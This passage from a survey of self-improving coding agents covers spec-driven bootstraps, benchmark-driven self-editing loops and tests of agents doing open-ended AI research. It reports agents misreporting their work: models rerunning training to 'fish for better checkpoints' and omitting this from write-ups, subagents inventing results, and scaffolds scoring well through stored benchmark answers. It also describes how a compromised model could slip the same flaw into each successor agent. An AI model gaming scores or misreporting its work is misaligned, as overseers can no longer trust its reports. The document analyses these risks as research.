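The experiment also requires a recent, capable base model. In the notation A = (θ, Σ), it rebuilds the scaffold Σ from a 926-word specification, but the ability to turn English into a program lies in the weights θ. Monperrus reports that earlier or smaller models produced invalid or faulty programs from the specification.

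Still, the method has an advantage over yoyo in that one short prompt could replace the generated agent if someone deleted it. Nobody could recover yoyo's code from the page in IDENTITY.md, because thousands of design decisions exist only in that code, which had passed 100,000 lines by June 2026.

Monperrus treats the specification as the lasting product and recommends reviewing it instead of the generated code. The specification should be short, ideally under 1,500 words, and describe what the agent does but not how. One way to find ambiguities is to have two independent models implement the same specification and compare the results. Attractor, a similar project by StrongDM, has a specification of about 34,900 words. Monperrus takes this as evidence that longer specifications are workable, but says they make the result harder to check.

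### The trusting-trust problem

Using one program to build its successor raises a security problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the login program when compiling it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it recognizes its own source code.

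The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and restores the original source code. When someone rebuilds the compiler from the clean source, the installed version puts both changes back, so even a careful reading of the source code will not reveal the attack.

According to Monperrus, a coding agent could carry a similar fault in the model weights, the service it uses to reach the model, or the environment it runs in. Nobody can read the weights like source code, and the company that supplies the model may change them at any time. A compromised model could insert the same flaw into each new agent, even if the specification is clean. The suggested precautions are to fix the model version, generate the code in a controlled environment and record everything the agent does. These make an attack easier to trace, but they don't show that the chosen model was sound.

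Monperrus describes a risk but does not demonstrate an attack. Unlike in Thompson's case, the generated agent is ordinary Python, so a person reading it could in principle see a flaw that the model wrote into the code. Reviewers lose that protection if they follow Monperrus's other recommendation and read only the specification. A malicious model may not need to alter the code at all, because the new agent calls the same model each time it runs.

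A bad edit in yoyo's loop could likewise persist by influencing the runs that make later edits. Because yoyo's commits are public, someone who reads them can detect such an edit more easily than a change inside a compiled program.

### Three starting conditions

Other loops, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, start from a benchmark score.

| | Fixed specification | Open ambition | Benchmark score |
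|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Monperrus's bootstrap | yoyo | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| What people supply | 926 words that a model drafted, an existing agent and a one-line prompt | About 200 lines of code, a goal, rules and a session script | A small agent, a set of tasks and fixed code for selecting versions |
| What determines the next change | An edit to the specification | The model's plan, under the script's priorities | The model's proposals, filtered by scores |
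| What a new version must pass | A comparison with the specification | A build, tests and a short review by the model | Benchmark tasks |
| When the work is complete | When the program satisfies the specification | No defined end | No defined end; the experiment's budget sets the limit |
| What success shows | The agent can reproduce the specified behavior | The edited program still passes its tests | The agent scores higher on those tasks |
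| What it can miss | Behavior outside the specification | Whether the edits make the agent better at programming | Abilities and harms that the tasks do not measure |

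## Small trials of what agents do with an open-ended prompt

yoyo's seed prompt lets the agent choose its own edits, but it also names a product to compete with. To find out what agents do without any goal, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told them to do whatever they wanted. Those agents could not edit their own code. Later trials, including one by the builder of a self-editing agent, gave agents more power but also a more definite task.

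### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a reflection and a plan, and the software immediately called the model again with that text and the earlier history. The agent could read, write and search a persistent memory, and could message a human operator, who answered briefly but did not start conversations. It had no other tools.

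The system prompt described the agent as "task-free" and contained the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." All 18 agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted the runs into three groups:

| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on its own thinking | Theorized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
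| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent worked on ant colony optimization, a search method modeled on the way ants mark good routes with scent. It proposed adding a negative scent for bad routes, worked out the mathematics for a small case and wrote a Python script to test the idea. It could not run code, so it described in text what the script would do. In the process, it found four bugs and predicted that its method would cause fewer failures.

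A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own memory instead. It then described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery and switched to predicting only the general type of its next action, which is easier to get right. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether an object is still the same object after all its parts are replaced, and moved on to theories of consciousness and the meaning of a finite existence.

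The differences between models look real, since OpenAI's two models account for six of the seven project runs. The consistency within each model is less certain. Three identical results out of three show, at 95% confidence, only that the model behaves this way more than about 37% of the time. Szeider also ran the models at low temperatures, which reduce the randomness in choosing each token and may have made repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and still appeared in all three groups.

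The setup probably encouraged introspection. The prompt included the line "You exist in cycles" and described each final response as a private note from the agent to itself, and the agent had little to work on except its own text. The operator also influenced the agents. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent took up finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal.

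No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. The agents had little opportunity to do either in ten cycles without access to a computer, so this is weak evidence about agents that have a shell and their own source code. All six models date from April to August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Loom and its one accepted edit

Loom is a small agent that can edit its own source code. Its developer, lispmeister, described it in *First Light* in March 2026. One copy, Prime, gives a task file to a second copy, the Lab, which works in an isolated virtual machine. The Lab edits the code and commits the result. Prime then runs the tests and either merges the change or discards it.

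The pipeline worked after 17 attempts, called generations. The last five finished without a failure, in 36 seconds on average. But a person had written every task file, and the tasks were trivial, such as adding a comment or counting files. The only edit to one of the agent's tools added line numbers to the file reader's output. The task file for that edit specified which function to change and how to align the numbers, and a person coordinated the steps by hand. lispmeister concluded that no generation had meaningfully changed the agent's own behavior, and that the self-improvement still depended on the user's judgment.

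A day later, *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) reported Loom's first autonomous self-modification. An automatic loop had made 17 further attempts, and Prime merged the last one, which took 56 seconds. The edit made two private functions public and added a file of tests for them. It did not change what the agent does, so the previous day's conclusion still held.

It is also doubtful that the agent chose this goal. lispmeister described the task as deliberately safe and said the agent had yet to choose a series of tasks for itself. The agent's own contribution was to make the functions public so that the tests could call them. Loom's measure of progress rewarded having more tests, so an agent could improve its result by writing a thousand tests that 1 equals 1. lispmeister pointed out this weakness but had not yet tried to exploit it.

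Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on its only attempt, while the cheaper Claude Haiku failed all ten of its attempts, but lispmeister was repairing the pipeline between runs. Haiku's first five attempts ran into a timing fault that made Prime look for a branch before it had arrived. A later Haiku edit passed all the tests, but the reviewing model rejected it over clutter that the pipeline had produced. Opus ran after lispmeister had fixed both problems, so these runs don't support lispmeister's conclusion that the limiting factor was the model and not the infrastructure.

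lispmeister then started a successor in which, as in Monperrus's bootstrap, an agent writes a complete new agent from a specification. On its first full cycle, as lispmeister (2026) reported in *CAMBRIAN: The Loop Closes*, the new agent failed 5 of its 59 tests and the existing agent discarded it. The cycle cost about 8 cents, although getting that far had cost more than $50. Two days later, after fixing two gaps in the specification, lispmeister (2026) reported in *CAMBRIAN: It Reproduces* that the agent had produced five working offspring in 44 minutes. The loop became reliable because people corrected the description of what to build.

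### Two tests of open-ended research

Choosing how to improve an agent resembles choosing a research direction, and in 2026 two groups tested agents on research itself. In both tests, people set the overall aim and the agent decided what to try.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (time on the specialized chips used for training) and no internet access.

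On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. The useful part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions that have no single score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have shifted away from what a model was built to handle. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and some GPU time for each question. The researchers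 who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the scaffold. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

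The agents' first ideas were good, and the researchers on both projects found them similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so giving up early left them with the least interesting ones.

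A separate reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The instructions required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had failed, which may have made a negative result more attractive.

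Kirgis and colleagues also tried something close to scaffold self-modification. After some pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes, gave too much weight to a single example and did not seem to fix the main problems. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this attempt may understate what the underlying model could do. The same may be true of its result in Epoch's test.

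### How far to trust an agent's account of its work

In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. This inflates a score, just as keeping the best of several equally good agent versions does. The transcripts show that both models recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements. Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also overstated how new and useful their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the work, which removes part of the benefit of delegating it.

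Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no case where an agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment to tell a better story. The agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to check such work and caught all five before the final draft.

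The choice of model does not explain this difference, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of the write-up for Epoch. This time it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. One possible explanation is that an agent could raise its score on Epoch's task by repeating runs, but could not improve a reviewer's opinion of a paper so easily. With so few runs, this is only a guess. If it is right, an agent's reports are less trustworthy in loops that select edits by benchmark score than in loops without a score.

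An agent's statements about itself also depend on which model writes them. After the ten cycles, Szeider had each of the six models continue every run and rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human). Although every model was given the same histories, Sonnet's ratings averaged 6.9 and GPT-5's averaged 1.6. If someone changes a self-modifying agent's base model, the new model may likewise draw different conclusions from the same journal.

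### Choosing a goal and carrying it out

Some evidence suggests that agents can carry out goals, but whether they can choose them is less clear. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

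Epoch's later runs also show that an agent can have the right idea and still fail to implement it fully. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

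Szeider's agents all found something to do, and the first hypotheses in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were ones that experts had also considered. The agents did worse at deciding whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was bad or that the test was too weak. A self-modifying agent faces the same decision whenever an edit fails its check. The statistical rules for accepting edits protect against keeping bad ones, but an agent that abandons good ideas after small tests will also stop improving.

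These results come from very few runs. Epoch measured the models against a single human invention. Kirgis and colleagues had two research questions and five runs, including the pilots, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Loom succeeded with Opus in a single attempt, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

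*ResearchGym* (2026) illustrates how misleading a single run can be. In that benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 attempted five research tasks three times each and improved on the supplied baseline in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the human researchers' own solution. Someone who saw only that run could have concluded that the agent was better than the researchers, although a run chosen at random had a 93% chance of being a failure.

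## Benchmark experiments in which agents rewrite their own scaffold

Five systems published between 2023 and 2025 established the use of benchmark scores to choose which version to develop next. The earliest is a short program that revises itself, and the latest is a coding agent that keeps an archive of its earlier versions.

The absolute scores in these experiments are out of date, because newer models do much better even with simple scaffolds. According to *EvoMAS* (2026), a paper on evolving teams of agents, the hand-built scaffold SWE-agent solved 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The experiments are still useful for comparing scaffolds that run on the same model.

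### STOP, an improver applied to its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an improver, a short program that tries to make another program better. It asks a language model for several candidate revisions, scores each one and returns the best:

s′ = I(u, s, L).

Here I is the improver, s is the program to improve, u is the function that scores it and L is the language model. The improver is a program too, so it can take the place of s. For that it needs a score of its own, and STOP uses the average result the improver achieves on a set of n tasks:

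û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L)).

Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

This is expensive, because scoring one candidate improver means running it on every task in the set.

The main test was to learn a hidden rule from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits had an odd or even sum. The average score on new instances rose over the first few rounds of self-editing with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%, although GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% against 61%).

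GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. Some of its strategies, such as replacing random bits of text, did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. The damaged improver then makes the next edit, so errors can accumulate.

The gains with GPT-4 carried over to other problems. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and ran it unchanged on five new tasks. It beat the seed improver on all of them, by 1.5 points on a version of the quadratic assignment problem and by 54 points on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. During self-editing, the model had received a template with placeholders instead of the original task, which may explain why its edits were general.

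Even without self-editing, a fixed program that kept revising its best solution until the budget ran out scored 64.2% on the bit-string task, about 3 points more than the seed improver.

### A separate designer, and an agent that patches itself

STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), searched for whole agents, but kept the designing agent separate from the agents it designs. The designer writes each agent as a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basics such as calls to the model.

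In each round, the designer looks at an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea and implements it. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, and the software tests the result on validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer can try to repair it up to five times. The new agent then joins the archive, whatever its score.

GPT-4 designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on DROP, a reading test, and 14.4 points on MGSM, a multilingual math test.

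The designer itself never changes, so a discovery can help it only as an example in the archive. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) found that the designer did worse when it saw every earlier agent, as in ADAS, than when it saw only the seven agents it had started with. Its best agent averaged 52.2% on test questions from four benchmarks with the full archive and 55.9% with only the starting agents. Showing it the seven highest scorers so far gave 55.2%, which was better than the full archive but no better than the starting agents alone.

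Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, removed the separate designer. If π is the agent's method for solving tasks, r its score and I the procedure that makes improvements, ADAS computes

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

with a fixed I. The Gödel Agent also rewrites I:

(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g),

where g is a general goal such as solving math problems accurately.

The agent does this while it is running. It can read its own functions from memory, test its current method, replace any function with new code (a technique called monkey patching), or call the improvement procedure again. Because the procedure calls itself, each call uses any changes the previous one made.

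Yin and colleagues started the agent with a prompt asking the model to reason step by step, which scores 28.0% on MGSM with GPT-3.5. After editing itself, the agent reached 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for the best ADAS design. On three other benchmarks it was ahead of ADAS by 1.5 points or less, with overlapping confidence intervals. A version without restrictions scored 90.6% on MGSM, mainly because the agent started sending questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o, whereas the main comparison had held the base model fixed.

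Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 trials on MGSM, and 14 trials ended with a worse agent than they had started with. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code. The MGSM score fell to 49.4% when errors were not caught and passed on to the next step.

### SICA, where the best version edits the next

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold and, unlike STOP and the Gödel Agent, can take on ordinary software projects. Its first version already had tools for files and shell commands, helper agents for parts of a task, and an overseer model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can cancel work that has gone off course.

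The loop tests the current version on a set of benchmarks and stores the results. It then takes the best version so far and tells it to look through the archive, choose an improvement and implement it in its own code. "Best" depends on a utility that combines the score with cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)).

If the agent reaches the 300-second limit, the loop halves its score, U. An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 scores 0.85, made up of 0.5 for correctness, 0.2 for cost and 0.15 for time. But a wrong answer that takes almost no time or money scores about 0.5, as much as a correct answer that takes nearly five minutes and $10. An edit that makes the agent fail faster can therefore raise U.

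Fifteen rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini for a reasoning helper, cost about $7,000 and gave these results:

| Benchmark | Start | Round 15 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 problems) | 17% | 51% | 53% |
| LiveCodeBench, competition-style programming (50 problems) | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Editing a file to match a target | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Finding where code defines a name | 35% | 40% | 43% |

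The standard error of a score on 50 problems is up to 7 points, so the rise on SWE-bench Verified is far too large to be luck, but the rise on LiveCodeBench could be. The SWE-bench Verified score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached its peak in the next round. The best version so far makes each edit, so a poor version like the one from round 13 does not have to make the next edit.

The starting score was low partly because of the five-minute time limit. The agent's first version could change a file only by overwriting it, which made many SWE-bench problems take longer than that. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing, which ordinary SWE-bench scores reflect less. With more time per problem, the agent might have started with a higher score and improved less.

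Self-editing brought little improvement in a second experiment, which used competition math (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The agent averaged 76% across the two, while o3-mini alone, at its high-effort setting, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps added by some edits interrupted a model that already reasons well.

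Early ideas also strongly influenced later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations on it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tries to avoid this kind of rut by letting any working version in its archive become the parent of a new one. Better versions are more likely to be chosen, and so are those with few offspring. If version i solves a share α_i of its test tasks and has n_i children that can still edit code, its weight is

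w_i = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n_i),

and its chance of selection is w_i divided by the sum of all weights. A version that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight drops to 0.1. A childless version that solves only 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the loop will still pick it now and then.

Next, OpenAI's o1 model diagnoses a task the parent failed, using the parent's code, the task log, the attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It must propose one improvement that would help on any project and write it up as a GitHub issue. The parent agent then works on the issue as it would any other programming task, but edits its own repository.

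Because the diagnosis includes the hidden tests, answers could leak into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The loop discards any new version that doesn't run or can no longer edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench experiment, 41 of 80 new versions passed this check. A version that passes stays in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, and the best agent's lineage included two such versions.

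Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, each new version attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two versions, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, the stages have 10 and 50 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

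| Version of the loop | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best version is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference, because without it one bad edit holds back every later version of the agent. Self-editing contributed less than a reader might assume from the headline scores, since a fixed editor, which was never updated with the improvements it found, still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench.

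The number of new versions that could still edit code is more direct evidence that edited agents become better editors. With the fixed editor, 26 of 80 could, compared with 41 in the full loop. Both loops relied on o1 for ideas, so the difference is in how well the agents carried them out. However, versions in the same family share faults, so the 80 versions are not independent trials.

The Polyglot scores also show the bias that comes from testing an agent on the same tasks used to select it. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%. Three runs of the full loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the process is fairly repeatable. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench or for the reduced loops.

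The agent developed on SWE-bench also outperformed the starting agent when both used other base models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent, and with o3-mini it solved 33.0%, against 23.0%. On Polyglot, which was not used in its development, it solved 28.9%. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks against the starting agent's 20.0%. A loop that used only Python tasks from Polyglot produced an agent that did about as well in other languages as one developed on all of them.

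The Polyglot agent's edits, however, helped stronger models only slightly. They raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The loop had used o3-mini for its Polyglot tests, and replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised the score slightly more than all 80 rounds of editing did.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The runs with a fixed editor or no archive had the same number of rounds but cost about $10,000 each, so these comparisons don't control for cost.

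### What people kept fixed

In all five systems, people chose the goal and the way to measure it. They also kept other parts out of the agent's reach:

| System | What makes the edit | What it can edit | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The current improver | The improver's code | Base model, tasks, scoring, limits on calls, number of rounds |
| ADAS | A separate designer | One function in the agents it designs | The designer, framework, archive and tasks |
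| Gödel Agent | The running agent | Its method and its improvement procedure | Goal, scoring and, in the main comparison, the base model |
| SICA | The best version so far | Its own codebase | Base models, utility formula, selection rule, time and cost limits |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A parent from the archive | Its own codebase | Base models, diagnosis by o1, archive, parent choice, tasks |

STOP and the Gödel Agent can edit the code that decides which edits to keep. This gives them more freedom, but a single bad edit can damage the code that should have rejected it. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep the deciding code separate from the code the agent edits, so a broken agent wastes one round and the loop can go back to an earlier version.

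### Building tools during the task

There are cheaper ways to improve an agent than a $22,000 search. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no search. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a hand-built scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a Bash shell. It adds instructions on how to write small scripts as tools, and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

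On all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, this helped every model tested:

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 to $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 to $0.48 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the reminder. On a sample of 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without the tool instructions, 64% with the instructions alone and 76% with the reminder as well. The 14-point gain shrinks to about 5 points on the full benchmark.

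As with STOP, a weak model did worse with the extra freedom. GPT-5-Nano's score on the same 50 problems fell from 44% to 14% because the model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with the self-editing systems on 60 SWE-bench Verified problems. It solved 65.0%, ahead of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine (53.3%) and SICA (50.0%). They took the other systems' scores from earlier work, and the lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is only five problems. The comparison is stronger evidence that Live-SWE-agent saves search time, since two of the earlier systems needed 512 and 1,231 hours of searching and it needed none.

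Agents that rewrite their own scaffold have only a small advantage over more elaborate human designs. Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-made tools for viewing and editing files, solved 43.6% with the same model. The difference of about 16 problems could easily be chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent only matched the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked at the time, and remained behind commercial ones.

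### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

An even simpler alternative is to keep the original scaffold and let it try each problem several times. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350. At that rate, the $22,000 for one run of the loop would buy almost 3,800 attempts, or about seven at every problem in SWE-bench Verified. Their comparisons don't include this baseline. The omission matters because the loop's own edits included repeated attempts, and its better agents cost more to run than the first one.

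Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did run a matched test, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. To evolve the scaffold they used AHE, which revises one scaffold for all the tasks. They also tried revising the scaffold separately for each task. The average scores were:

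| Use of the budget | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts, keep the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revise the same solution repeatedly | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Evolve one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revise the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The second column favors repeated attempts, because that method can submit whichever attempt passes the benchmark's tests, while the evolved scaffold gets one final attempt. But even when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts passes, the evolved scaffold solves 79.0% of tasks, compared with 82.0% for the original. In the first column, no method has the tests, and someone fixing a real bug rarely has them either. There, evolving the scaffold did no better than a single ordinary attempt, and it reduced GPT-5.4's score from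 75.3% to 69.7%.

The search ran for only five rounds, which may be too few for the kind of progress that the Darwin Gödel Machine made over 80. An evolved scaffold can also be reused on later tasks without further search, while repeated attempts must be run again for each task. That advantage depends on the edits working on new tasks, however, and Wang and colleagues found only limited improvement on tasks the search had not used.

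*EvoMAS* reports the opposite result on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its evolved teams of agents solved 42.7% of problems using 29 million tokens. Ten attempts by SWE-agent, with a model choosing the best, solved 37.8% using 40 million tokens. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the evolved teams led by 7.7 points at a matched budget. The model choosing among SWE-agent's attempts had no access to the tests, so its mistakes limited what repeated attempts could achieve. The search also produced teams of agents instead of having one agent rewrite itself, so it supports automated scaffold design more than self-editing.

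Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from evolved scaffolds into three parts. They first gave the original scaffold as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote, and attributed any improvement to the extra computation. They then removed shortcuts from the evolved scaffold that work only on the benchmark, such as stored answers, and counted the resulting drop as overfitting. The remaining gain is an upper limit on real improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

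In 21 settings where the gain was statistically significant, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most 32% for other causes. In an extreme case, the scaffold evolved for ALFWorld's simulated household tasks scored 100% using fixed rules and no longer called the base model.

Gains on software tasks held up better. In all five SWE-bench settings with significant gains, more than half of the gain remained after both corrections, and in three of them all of it did. But the evolved scaffolds from two of those three settings did worse than the original on new tasks, so even a gain with no detected shortcut may not transfer.

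In most of these settings, a strong model edited the scaffold of a weaker one. A model edited its own scaffold in only three, all using Claude Opus 4.8 with AHE. The 48.6-point gain on a math benchmark came entirely from overfitting. Extra computation accounted for three quarters of the gain on a test of creative association, and there was no gain on SWE-bench.

The matched comparisons include a clear success for editing the scaffold. Wang and colleagues found that revising the scaffold for each game scored 80% higher on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 than repeatedly revising the solution with a fixed scaffold, and 11% higher on a second set of games from EdgeBench. They attribute this to long tasks with detailed feedback and unfamiliar rules, which leave more to learn than another attempt at a familiar kind of bug.

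An evolved scaffold that works on new tasks saves money only if people use it enough to recover the cost of the search. El and colleagues added that cost to the cost of running the agents the search produced. On DROP and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best agent from the search became cheaper per correct answer than a hand-built one after about 15,000 questions, but on the other two benchmarks they tested, it never did.

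## Experiments on choosing which self-edits to keep

SICA always lets its best version make the next edit, and the Darwin Gödel Machine favors high scorers when it picks a parent. Both rules are based on the assumption that an agent with a good benchmark score is also a good starting point for further edits, which may be wrong. For example, an edit that makes an agent attempt every task three times may raise its score immediately without helping later edits improve it further. An edit that gives the agent a clearer log of its own errors may bring no gain until later edits make use of the log. Several newer systems use other selection rules, and one of them keeps or rejects edits without running any benchmark tasks.

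### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) used completed searches to test the assumption that higher-scoring agents produce better descendants. A search forms a tree, with the starting agent at the root and each edited version attached to its parent. They compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.38, respectively. An agent's score was therefore only a weak predictor of how well its best descendant would score.

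The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. (The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley.) An agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum over every a′ in the final clade of a.

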